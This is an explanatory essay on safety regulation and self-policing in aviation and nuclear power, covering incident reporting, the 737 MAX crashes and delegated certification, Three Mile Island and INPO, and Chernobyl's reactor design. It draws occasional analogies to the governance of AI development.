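The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a reporting programme for smaller operators, had this problem in 2025. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) showed monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. By the same calculation, a fall that large would happen through luck alone less than one time in a thousand. More data can rule out luck, but the foundation still could not tell whether its members were flying more safely, facing fewer winter hazards or simply reporting less. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, thought lower participation was more likely, because reports to NASA had stayed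 high.

Analysts also need to compare the number of reports with the number of flights. Reports to ASRS fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much air travel. The near misses have to share causes with the accidents analysts want to prevent. For example, a drop in reports of pilots straying from their altitude would not help analysts estimate the risk of a fuel tank exploding. And one confusing chart can produce dozens of related reports, so the true uncertainty is larger than the coin-toss calculation gives.

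### From company reports to shared data

Many airlines now run reporting programmes under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' union. Like United's scheme in 1974, these can pick up problems specific to one company. NASA's *ASRS*, which defends the agency's own system, warns that a company may suppress information that could embarrass it, expose it to lawsuits or help a competitor. Most of these programmes support sharing their data with NASA, which helps close the gap in information sharing that the Flight 514 inquiry exposed.

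After a run of crashes in the 1990s, the government and airlines began to study safety data together. In April 1998 the FAA set a goal of cutting fatal accidents per flight hour by 80% by 2007, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a joint group of government and industry experts, took on the work for commercial flying. It ranks the main causes of fatal accidents and agrees on measures against them. A related programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools data so that analysts can look for hazards across many airlines.

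Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, said in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that organisations had needed to know that sharing their data would not lead to enforcement before they would do it.

According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. CAST measures this risk in "full planeload equivalents", where a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one and a crash that kills half of them counts as a half. From 2000 to 2022 the total was 13.9, or about one planeload every 20 months. A single disaster can still change a year's result greatly.

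The 83% fall doesn't show how much CAST or near-miss reporting achieved. As with accident investigation, other improvements came at the same time, and an unusually bad run of crashes will probably be followed by better years even if a new programme does nothing. CAST's early work also drew on past accidents. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that it addressed problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents in 1988–1997. If that work saved lives, the investigators of those crashes deserve much of the credit.

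### Who reports, and who acts on the reports

NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. Nobody knows how many near misses go unreported, so a count of reports cannot show how common a hazard is. People also choose whether to report, so the mix of reporters can change. In the late 1970s controllers filed 44.5% of the reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but in February 2026 they filed only 3%. Controllers now have a separate reporting programme with its own protections, so the drop probably doesn't mean that they stopped seeing hazards.

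Pilots often file reports to obtain the waiver, according to AOPA, a pilots' association, so the reports probably also overstate the share of events that could bring a penalty.

Reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. After the January 2025 collision, investigators counted close encounters near Washington using data from a voluntary reporting system. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the FAA could have used that data at any time, according to FlightGlobal. Gizmodo reported that reviewers had instead looked at such near-collisions case by case, which made a pattern hard to see. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and keep a public database of where they happen.

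## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and delegated certification

By 2018 American aviation had an independent accident board, several channels for reporting near misses, and a regulator that had to approve every airliner design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that US airlines lost only one passenger in the decade before October 2019. Yet two airliners of a new Boeing model that the FAA had approved, the 737 MAX, crashed abroad. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

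In both crashes, a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA knew within nine days of the Lion Air crash that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, but it let the fleet keep flying.

### What MCAS did

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with the older models. Similar handling also helped Boeing sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training.

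A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls. When one sensor showed a steep angle and the wing flaps were up, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS activated again.

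Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. That version needed two signals, a steep angle of attack and a strong acceleration, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where a stall does not bring strong acceleration, so it dropped the acceleration signal. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could now trigger large, repeated stabiliser movements.

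Boeing accepted this because it counted the pilots as the backup. Pilots already knew a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", which included cutting electrical power to the stabiliser with two switches, and federal guidance assumed that they would react within four seconds. The most detailed account of the design is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It reports that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA, which the rules did not require it to do.

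Boeing had also finished analyzing sensor failures before it expanded MCAS, and it decided that the change did not require a new analysis. It judged repeated false activations to be no worse than a single one.

### What Boeing told pilots and the FAA

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement, on the grounds that unnecessary information might confuse them. Its staff also wanted to avoid additional certification work and pilot training, and an email from June 2013 describes a plan to do so by presenting MCAS as part of an existing function. Boeing also knew that a light warning pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the MAX fleet, but it kept delivering the aircraft.

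The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but different offices received different information about it. Boeing told the officials who set training requirements that MCAS would operate only far outside normal flight. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

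### Delegated certification

Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's employees do part of the regulator's work. The FAA authorises Boeing to run a unit whose engineers determine, on the FAA's behalf, whether designs meet federal rules. Boeing pays and manages these engineers. AI developers also test their own models, but no American regulator has delegated that testing to them.

The case for delegation is that a company's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone in government could, and that the FAA could not afford to hire enough engineers to do the same work. In March 2019 Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Safety had also improved for decades while the system was in place. The international panel took no position on whether delegation was desirable, although it asked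 the FAA to improve communication.

When a regulator delegates certification, the company's engineers may hesitate to report a problem that would delay their employer's product, and the regulator may lose the expertise to notice what they leave out. In 2016 a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them to the FAA. Boeing did not make adequate changes. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the international panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff.

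The FAA's own specialists sometimes lost arguments with Boeing too. In a February 2015 letter, included in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record, they wrote that fragments from a broken engine could disable the MAX's rudder controls, and they asked for significant improvements. FAA managers later accepted Boeing's design. The House committee's staff described the FAA's relationship with Boeing as regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 43% of the FAA safety employees who responded said the agency delegated too much.

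Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had met the regulations. If so, the regulations were inadequate. The panel warned that as software systems interact less predictably, an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

### The months between the crashes

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft. A mechanic in Bali had just fitted a refurbished sensor, and its false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down on the flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cutout switches. Afterwards, the captain logged several warnings but did not mention the stabiliser or the switches. The next crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

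On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to update the flight manual with instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. Boeing told airlines about MCAS that month, and American Airlines pilots were furious that they had not known about it. When their union met Boeing officials on 27 November, one official called MCAS "just a little bit of software" and predicted a fix in about six weeks.

FAA engineers then estimated how many crashes MCAS would cause if Boeing never changed it. Their analysis, dated 3 December, rested on these assumptions:

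- The fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and fly for 30 years.
- One pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false activation.
- Each crash would kill everyone aboard, plus five bystanders for every 100 occupants.

Analysts predicted more than 15 crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths. An FAA review board considered their analysis on 11 December. According to the accompanying form, the risk was "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines installed new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

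A rough calculation shows how officials could reach that conclusion. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At the rate Boeing was delivering the MAX, the fleet would fly about 250 aircraft-years between early December and July. The chance of a crash in that time would be between 2% and 3%.

But the result depended heavily on how many pilots were assumed to respond incorrectly. If the figure were one in ten rather than one in 100, the chance of a crash before the fix would be more than 20%. The evidence available in December gave little support for the lower figure. Of the two crews known to have faced the fault on a passenger flight, one had crashed and the other had needed help from an extra pilot. Two flights are far too few for a reliable rate, and neither crew had seen the FAA's new instructions. Still, the two flights were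 a reason to test a much higher failure rate before leaving the fleet in service.

Later reviews also criticised the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that it did not fully account for uncertainty when the FAA compared its results with safety thresholds. According to HSToday's summary of a later inspector general's report, the FAA lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations and had not updated the underlying guidance in over a decade.

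The FAA could have grounded the aircraft at any time. Ali Bahrami, its head of safety, told House investigators that officials had decided the design changes could wait because "pilots are part of the system". He also said he was unfamiliar with the details of the risk analysis, and the committee never learned which senior officials had seen it. Boeing later said it and the FAA had agreed to begin by reinforcing existing procedures, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*.

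Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In late January, the company told the FAA that MCAS did not affect flight safety or the skills pilots needed, and proposed reading-only training. In February, an FAA office drafted a review that found no rule violations by Boeing. Six days after the draft's date, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off".

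### Who could stop the fleet

On 10 March a sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight. The crew knew about the cutout switches and used them, but at high speed they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft crashed.

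China and many other countries grounded the MAX within two days. Engineers in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing also recommended grounding it, because the two crashes looked alike. One engineer's draft analysis put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard, according to Wallace's *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*. Senior officials decided to wait for better data, and some evidence did suggest the crashes had different causes. On the evening of 12 March, the FAA still said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

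The next day Boeing showed Bahrami satellite data in which the two flights followed similar paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage that showed the flaps had been up, as they had to be for MCAS to activate. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

Regulators abroad had acted with less information, and they would have looked rash if the causes had turned out different. Grounding an airliner strands passengers and costs airlines and manufacturers a lot of money, so a regulator cannot do it on every suspicion. But the FAA already knew of a fault, had seen one crash and had predicted more.

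The FAA understood the essential problem within days of the first crash, although Indonesia's final report took a year, so preventing the Ethiopian Airlines crash did not require a faster investigation. A prompt investigation can prevent a second disaster only if someone has the power to halt operations and is willing to use it before the evidence is complete. The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes grounding decisions, and the FAA agreed.

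### The 2020 reform and the door plug

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. This time, the FAA's own staff judged whether the design changes met the rules, instead of delegating that judgment to Boeing's engineers. The new MCAS compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time they detect a steep angle. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

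In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a pilot's command, and explain how it might fail. The FAA must approve the engineers a company chooses to act on its behalf, and it can fine companies that interfere with them. The law also gave whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees, contractors and suppliers. A year later, whistleblowers were still describing understaffed FAA offices and a risk of undue pressure, according to the Democratic staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

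On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a two-month-old Alaska Airlines MAX over Oregon. Nobody died. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Boeing workers had removed the plug to repair rivets, and that nobody put back its four bolts or documented the job. Factory workers told investigators that they had felt pressured to work too fast.

The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours and refused to let Boeing expand MAX production. It moved far faster than in 2018, but the decision was easier because a hole in the fuselage left no doubt that something was wrong, and mechanics could check the other aircraft for the same fault.

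The accident also showed that the FAA had been missing problems in Boeing's factories. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective. FAA policy required only 18 audits a year for Boeing and all its suppliers, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). The FAA exceeded its minimum number of audits from 2021 to 2023, yet Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft without the bolts in October 2023.

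In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. The alleged violations included a Boeing employee pressing a colleague who held delegated FAA authority to approve a MAX that the colleague thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The 2020 law had not ended such pressure, but the FAA detected this case and acted on it. Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019.

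By mid-2026 the inspector general had found another automatic feature of the MAX that pilots did not know enough about. After a bird strike, a device that protects the engine from further damage can let smoke into the aircraft. This happened on two flights in 2023, once in the passenger cabin and once in the cockpit. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reported that training simulators did not adequately reproduce the device or the smoke. The inspector general urged the FAA to warn pilots and make sure airlines trained them for it.

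## Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's self-inspection

The FAA had a conflict of interest over the 737 MAX because it relied on engineers whom Boeing paid. The first regulator of American nuclear power, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had a conflict among its own duties. Under a 1954 law, it made nuclear weapons, promoted commercial reactors and regulated the reactors' safety. Congress moved the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974. Five years later, the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant occurred at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the power companies responded by setting up their own inspectorate.

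### A regulator created without a disaster

The conflict was visible by 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it would be safe there. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) reports that the AEC's chairman let slip that he planned to attend the ground-breaking while his staff were still reviewing the application. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. It then voted three to one to allow construction, on condition that the group resolve the doubts before starting the reactor. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but no one was hurt.

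Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC after the 1956 dispute but advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to find qualified people. Senator Clinton Anderson instead proposed holding public hearings on every reactor and publishing the experts' reports. The AEC disliked both ideas but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to an insurance bill it badly wanted.

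That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant it was building unless Congress dealt with the rest of the risk. The act added $500 million of government cover and limited the industry's liability to the total. Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage from an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that an accident can still cause more harm than a liability cap covers. Victims would then have to ask Congress for the difference.

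In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a levy on the industry. If an accident used up one plant's private insurance, the owners of all the others would have to contribute up to $5 million per reactor. The maximum is now more than $150 million. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how safely its competitors run their plants.

By the early 1970s, disputes over emergency cooling, radiation limits and nuclear waste had damaged trust in the AEC, and critics compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. The final push came with the oil embargo of 1973–74, when President Nixon asked for an agency that could license reactors faster. Congress gave the AEC's development work to one new agency and its regulatory work to another, the NRC, which opened in January 1975. The United States separated its nuclear regulator from its nuclear promoter without a catastrophe forcing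 it to, but this took 18 years, and some supporters wanted more reactors sooner.

### The accident

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the equipment that removed heat from Three Mile Island's second reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after a shutdown. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes what followed:

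1. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let out steam. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.
2. A control-room light indicated that the valve had closed. In fact, the light showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close it.
3. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace it.
4. The operators had no instrument showing the water level around the core, where the fuel is. They relied on the level in a connected tank, which was high because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into it. They feared that the tank would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency pumps.
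5. The water fell below the top of the core, which overheated. About half of it melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. According to the commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve stuck open.

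The control room made the operators' mistake easier to make. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. They were also used to ignoring alarms. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 lit.

The thick building around the reactor held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. About two million people in the area received an average dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. But for several days officials feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and about 144,000 people left their homes before the NRC worked out that the bubble contained too little oxygen to burn.

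### The warnings from Davis-Besse

In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also cut back the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the event did no serious harm.

Several people understood the danger, but neither the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, nor the NRC passed their warnings on to the plants. A senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned 13 months before Three Mile Island that operators needed clearer instructions. An NRC official described the likely operator error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, also studied the problem, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer his report. Babcock & Wilcox also did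 not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants it had supplied.

Three Mile Island might not have made good use of a warning anyway. The Kemeny Commission found that analysts without nuclear backgrounds screened reports from other plants, that summaries took months to reach the training department, and that the department held one two-hour class a year on them. The plant's own relief valve had stuck open a year before the accident, and the company had responded by installing the misleading light.

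In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure "structural secrecy". The division of labour keeps information from the people who could act on it, even though nobody sets out to hide it. They argue that frontier developers have the same weakness, because safety researchers and the managers who decide on releases work in separate parts of the company.

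### What the Kemeny Commission found and the NRC changed

The Kemeny Commission criticised the operators' decisions but put much of the responsibility on the people who had trained, equipped and regulated them. It found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it neglected overall safety. The 1974 law had changed the agency's duties, but one of the NRC's own commissioners told the Kemeny Commission that it was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The commission also reported that NRC officials could label a safety problem "generic" if it affected many plants, then license each plant without solving it.

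The commission wanted to replace the NRC with a new agency under a single head. Carter kept the NRC's structure, replaced its chairman and asked Congress to give the new chairman more power, according to Bowdoin College's *President Carter's Measured Response*.

The NRC suspended new operating licences until 1980 and made several lasting changes:

- It set stricter standards for training, testing and licensing operators, and encouraged plants to use simulators.
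- It had companies review their control rooms and instruments.
- It expanded a programme begun in 1977, so that at least two NRC inspectors worked full-time at each plant.
- It opened an office to analyse operating data from all plants, the job nobody had done after Davis-Besse.
- It required plans for evacuating everyone within 10 miles.

The evacuation rule unexpectedly gave state and local governments a way to obstruct nuclear plants, because the evacuation plans depended on their help. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed not to operate it.

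*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), a report by the government watchdog group POGO, disputed the NRC's claim that its oversight had improved and accused the agency of letting serious problems go unresolved for years. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) recounts that at Davis-Besse, for example, the NRC recommended an extra backup pump in 1979 but gave the company time to study alternatives. In 1985, before the company had installed the pump, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system the pump was meant to support.

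### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The NRC had also made little use of a study from which it could have learned the danger of small leaks. In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a severe reactor accident. His team used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into smaller failures and combines their probabilities.

One of its tools is the fault tree, in which analysts start with the accident and work backwards to its possible causes. If several failures must happen together, analysts multiply their probabilities. If any one of several failures could cause the accident, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. Here is a simplified tree for a stuck relief valve, with invented numbers.

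- Core damage requires all three of the following:
  - The relief valve sticks open: 0.04 times a year (it opens twice a year and sticks once in 50 openings).
  - The operators fail to close the backup valve in time: 1 in 10.
  - The core gets too little emergency water, for either of two reasons:
    - The pumps fail: 1 in 1,000.
    - The operators cut the flow: 1 in 10.

The chance of too little water is 0.001 + 0.1, or 0.101. Core damage should therefore happen 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.101 times a year, or about once in 2,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If the analysts had considered only pump failures and overlooked the chance that operators might cut the flow, their estimate would have been once in 250,000 reactor-years.

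Even the higher estimate is too low, because multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. At Three Mile Island, the operators thought the relief valve was closed, so they did not close the backup valve, and the same mistake made it seem safe to cut the flow of cooling water. If operators who miss a stuck valve go on to cut the flow nine times in ten, the estimate rises to about one accident in 280 reactor-years.

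Equipment can fail together too. In March 1975 a technician using a candle to check for air leaks set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems meant to back each other up.

Rasmussen's report, published in 1975, found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and could be just as harmful. By 1979 American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years. The Kemeny commissioners concluded from Rasmussen's figures that an accident like Three Mile Island "should have been expected" in that time. The NRC had reason to doubt what the study said about the total risk, but not to ignore what it had found about small leaks. Reviewers had objected that the study's data did not support the reassuring comparisons in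 its summary, such as those with plane crashes and dam failures, and the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary two months before the accident.

### How the industry inspects itself

The Kemeny Commission also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", because meeting the government's rules did not guarantee safety. Two months later, in December 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. They pay for it, and its board consists mainly of their chief executives.

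INPO's main work is peer inspection. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a model for oil companies, described its methods in 2011. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched the staff at work and in simulator exercises. The plant's operator then had to explain how it would correct each problem. INPO arranged help for weak plants, and the borrowed inspectors took good ideas back to their own companies.

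The inspectors avoid checklists and look for excellence, a higher standard than compliance. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO also circulates warnings about events at other plants, something Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC failed to do in 1978.

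INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on three other kinds of pressure. The first is embarrassment. INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the ratings from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare. An executive with a bad rating has to face people whose own businesses would suffer if his plant had an accident. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, called the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO" in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

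Insurance adds a financial penalty. A study for the Kemeny Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.9 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, mostly for replacement electricity. Power companies then formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to cover such costs, and it receives INPO's reports. Jack Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

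The NRC backs both with its power to close a plant. INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a site. According to GAO, the NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not keep copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action.

### Peach Bottom

The shutdown of Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, showed how much INPO depends on the NRC. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had not fixed the problems. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

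The company now had to buy replacement electricity and could not restart the plant without the NRC's consent. At first, the company concentrated on the operators' behaviour. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, told the company that the problem was its senior management and corporate culture. Within weeks, the company's president resigned and its chairman announced his early retirement. The plant began to return to service in 1989.

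INPO had recognised the plant's problems well before the shutdown but could not make the company solve them. The NRC could stop the reactors, but it does not choose a company's executives. The company took INPO's criticism much more seriously once it was losing money every day and needed to persuade a regulator that it had changed. An INPO for AI would have no regulator with comparable power behind it in the United States today.

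### How much INPO can claim

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors produced about 60% of their maximum possible output. By 2010 they had exceeded 90% for three consecutive years, so the average reactor was generating about 50% more electricity. Camacho also cites MIT research from 1998 that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work reduced unexpected shutdowns.

The timing makes it hard to give INPO most of the credit. The starting figure was unusually low because several reactors were closed for changes after the accident. In government statistics, average output was about 65% of the maximum in 1978 and 66% in 1990, after a decade of INPO's work, then rose to 88% by 2000. During the 1990s, stronger companies bought weaker plants, some poor performers closed, and competition in electricity markets made each day of shutdown more expensive. These changes fit the dates at least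 as well as the possibility that INPO needed ten years to change habits. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the power companies' own teams "deserve the bulk of the credit".

Output also measures reliability better than safety. Safety has probably improved since 1979, but the accident record alone cannot show by how much. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since then without another meltdown. At the earlier rate of one meltdown in roughly 400 reactor-years, we would expect about ten, and the chance of having none would be about one in 22,000. But that rate is very uncertain because it is based on one accident. If the true rate had always been one in 4,000, the industry would have had about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 400 reactor-years and a 37% chance of none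 in the next 4,000, a combination that would be unlucky but not astonishing.

INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's, because the NRC's reforms began at the same time. Every power company with a reactor also belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison.

INPO's inspections did not prevent a third serious event at Davis-Besse. In 2002 workers found that acid in the cooling water had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites GAO's finding that the company had ignored several warning signs of corrosion. The NRC's resident inspectors had also missed the danger.

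### The price of secrecy

Because of INPO's secrecy, people who live near a badly rated plant do not know its rating, and outsiders cannot check whether INPO's judgments are sound. The secrecy has also led the NRC to publish less. In 1991 GAO found that over two years the NRC had issued about 180 public safety notices but had decided not to issue about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices even when INPO had already warned the industry.

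INPO's officials told GAO that publicity would make companies defensive. They said staff would be less open with inspectors, and managers would focus on satisfying the rules and avoiding criticism instead of improving. In 1990 a federal court accepted that the NRC would work less effectively if it could not keep INPO's reports confidential, and an appeals court upheld the result in 1992.

Publishing INPO's ratings could plausibly make employees less candid, because INPO has no power to demand information and its inspectors depend on what employees tell them. But INPO has never published its ratings, so nobody knows how much candour it would lose. NASA publishes pilots' reports with the names removed, and pilots still file them. Anonymity would be harder for INPO to maintain, since an expert could often recognise one of a few dozen nuclear sites from the details.

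The secrecy is easier to defend because plants must also report significant events directly to the NRC, which publishes those reports and conducts its own inspections. As this public oversight weakens, people have to rely more on INPO's word that a plant is safe. The NRC cut back one type of special inspection as early as 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. In 2026, Camacho reports, the NRC was planning to reduce inspections at power plants again, and Nieh justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

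Some new companies are reluctant to join. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal programme to start up advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

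## Chernobyl and the international nuclear safety treaties

American power companies founded INPO because an accident at one plant threatened them all. Governments faced the same problem after 26 April 1986, when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and radioactive material drifted across Europe. Although the Cold War was still going on, they agreed on two treaties within five months. By 1994 there were also a third treaty, an operators' association and a severity scale for nuclear events, but none of the five lets outsiders shut down a country's reactor.

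### The accident

The staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether, in a blackout, the slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until diesel generators took over. They planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power dropped to 30 and they could raise it only to 200. They ran the test anyway, with almost all the control rods pulled out of the core. These rods absorb neutrons, which slows the chain reaction.

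The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two features that made this extremely dangerous. INSAG, the safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains both in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

Water absorbs some neutrons, so when it boiled away in an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, the chain reaction could speed up and boil more water. Operators can control a reactor only because a small fraction of its neutrons, written β, appear seconds late. If reactivity, which measures the reactor's tendency to gain power, rises above β, the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. Losing all the water would have lowered reactivity by 2β in a core of fresh fuel, but raised it by 4β to 5β in a core that had been running for a long time.

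The other was the design of the control rods. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out before the absorbing part arrived. Fully inserting the rods to stop the reactor took 18 seconds, and because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, their descent could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the core.

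During the test the pumps slowed, more water boiled, and an emergency shutdown inserted the control rods into the core. The power surged and the reactor exploded. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but INSAG thinks the rods probably played a decisive part.

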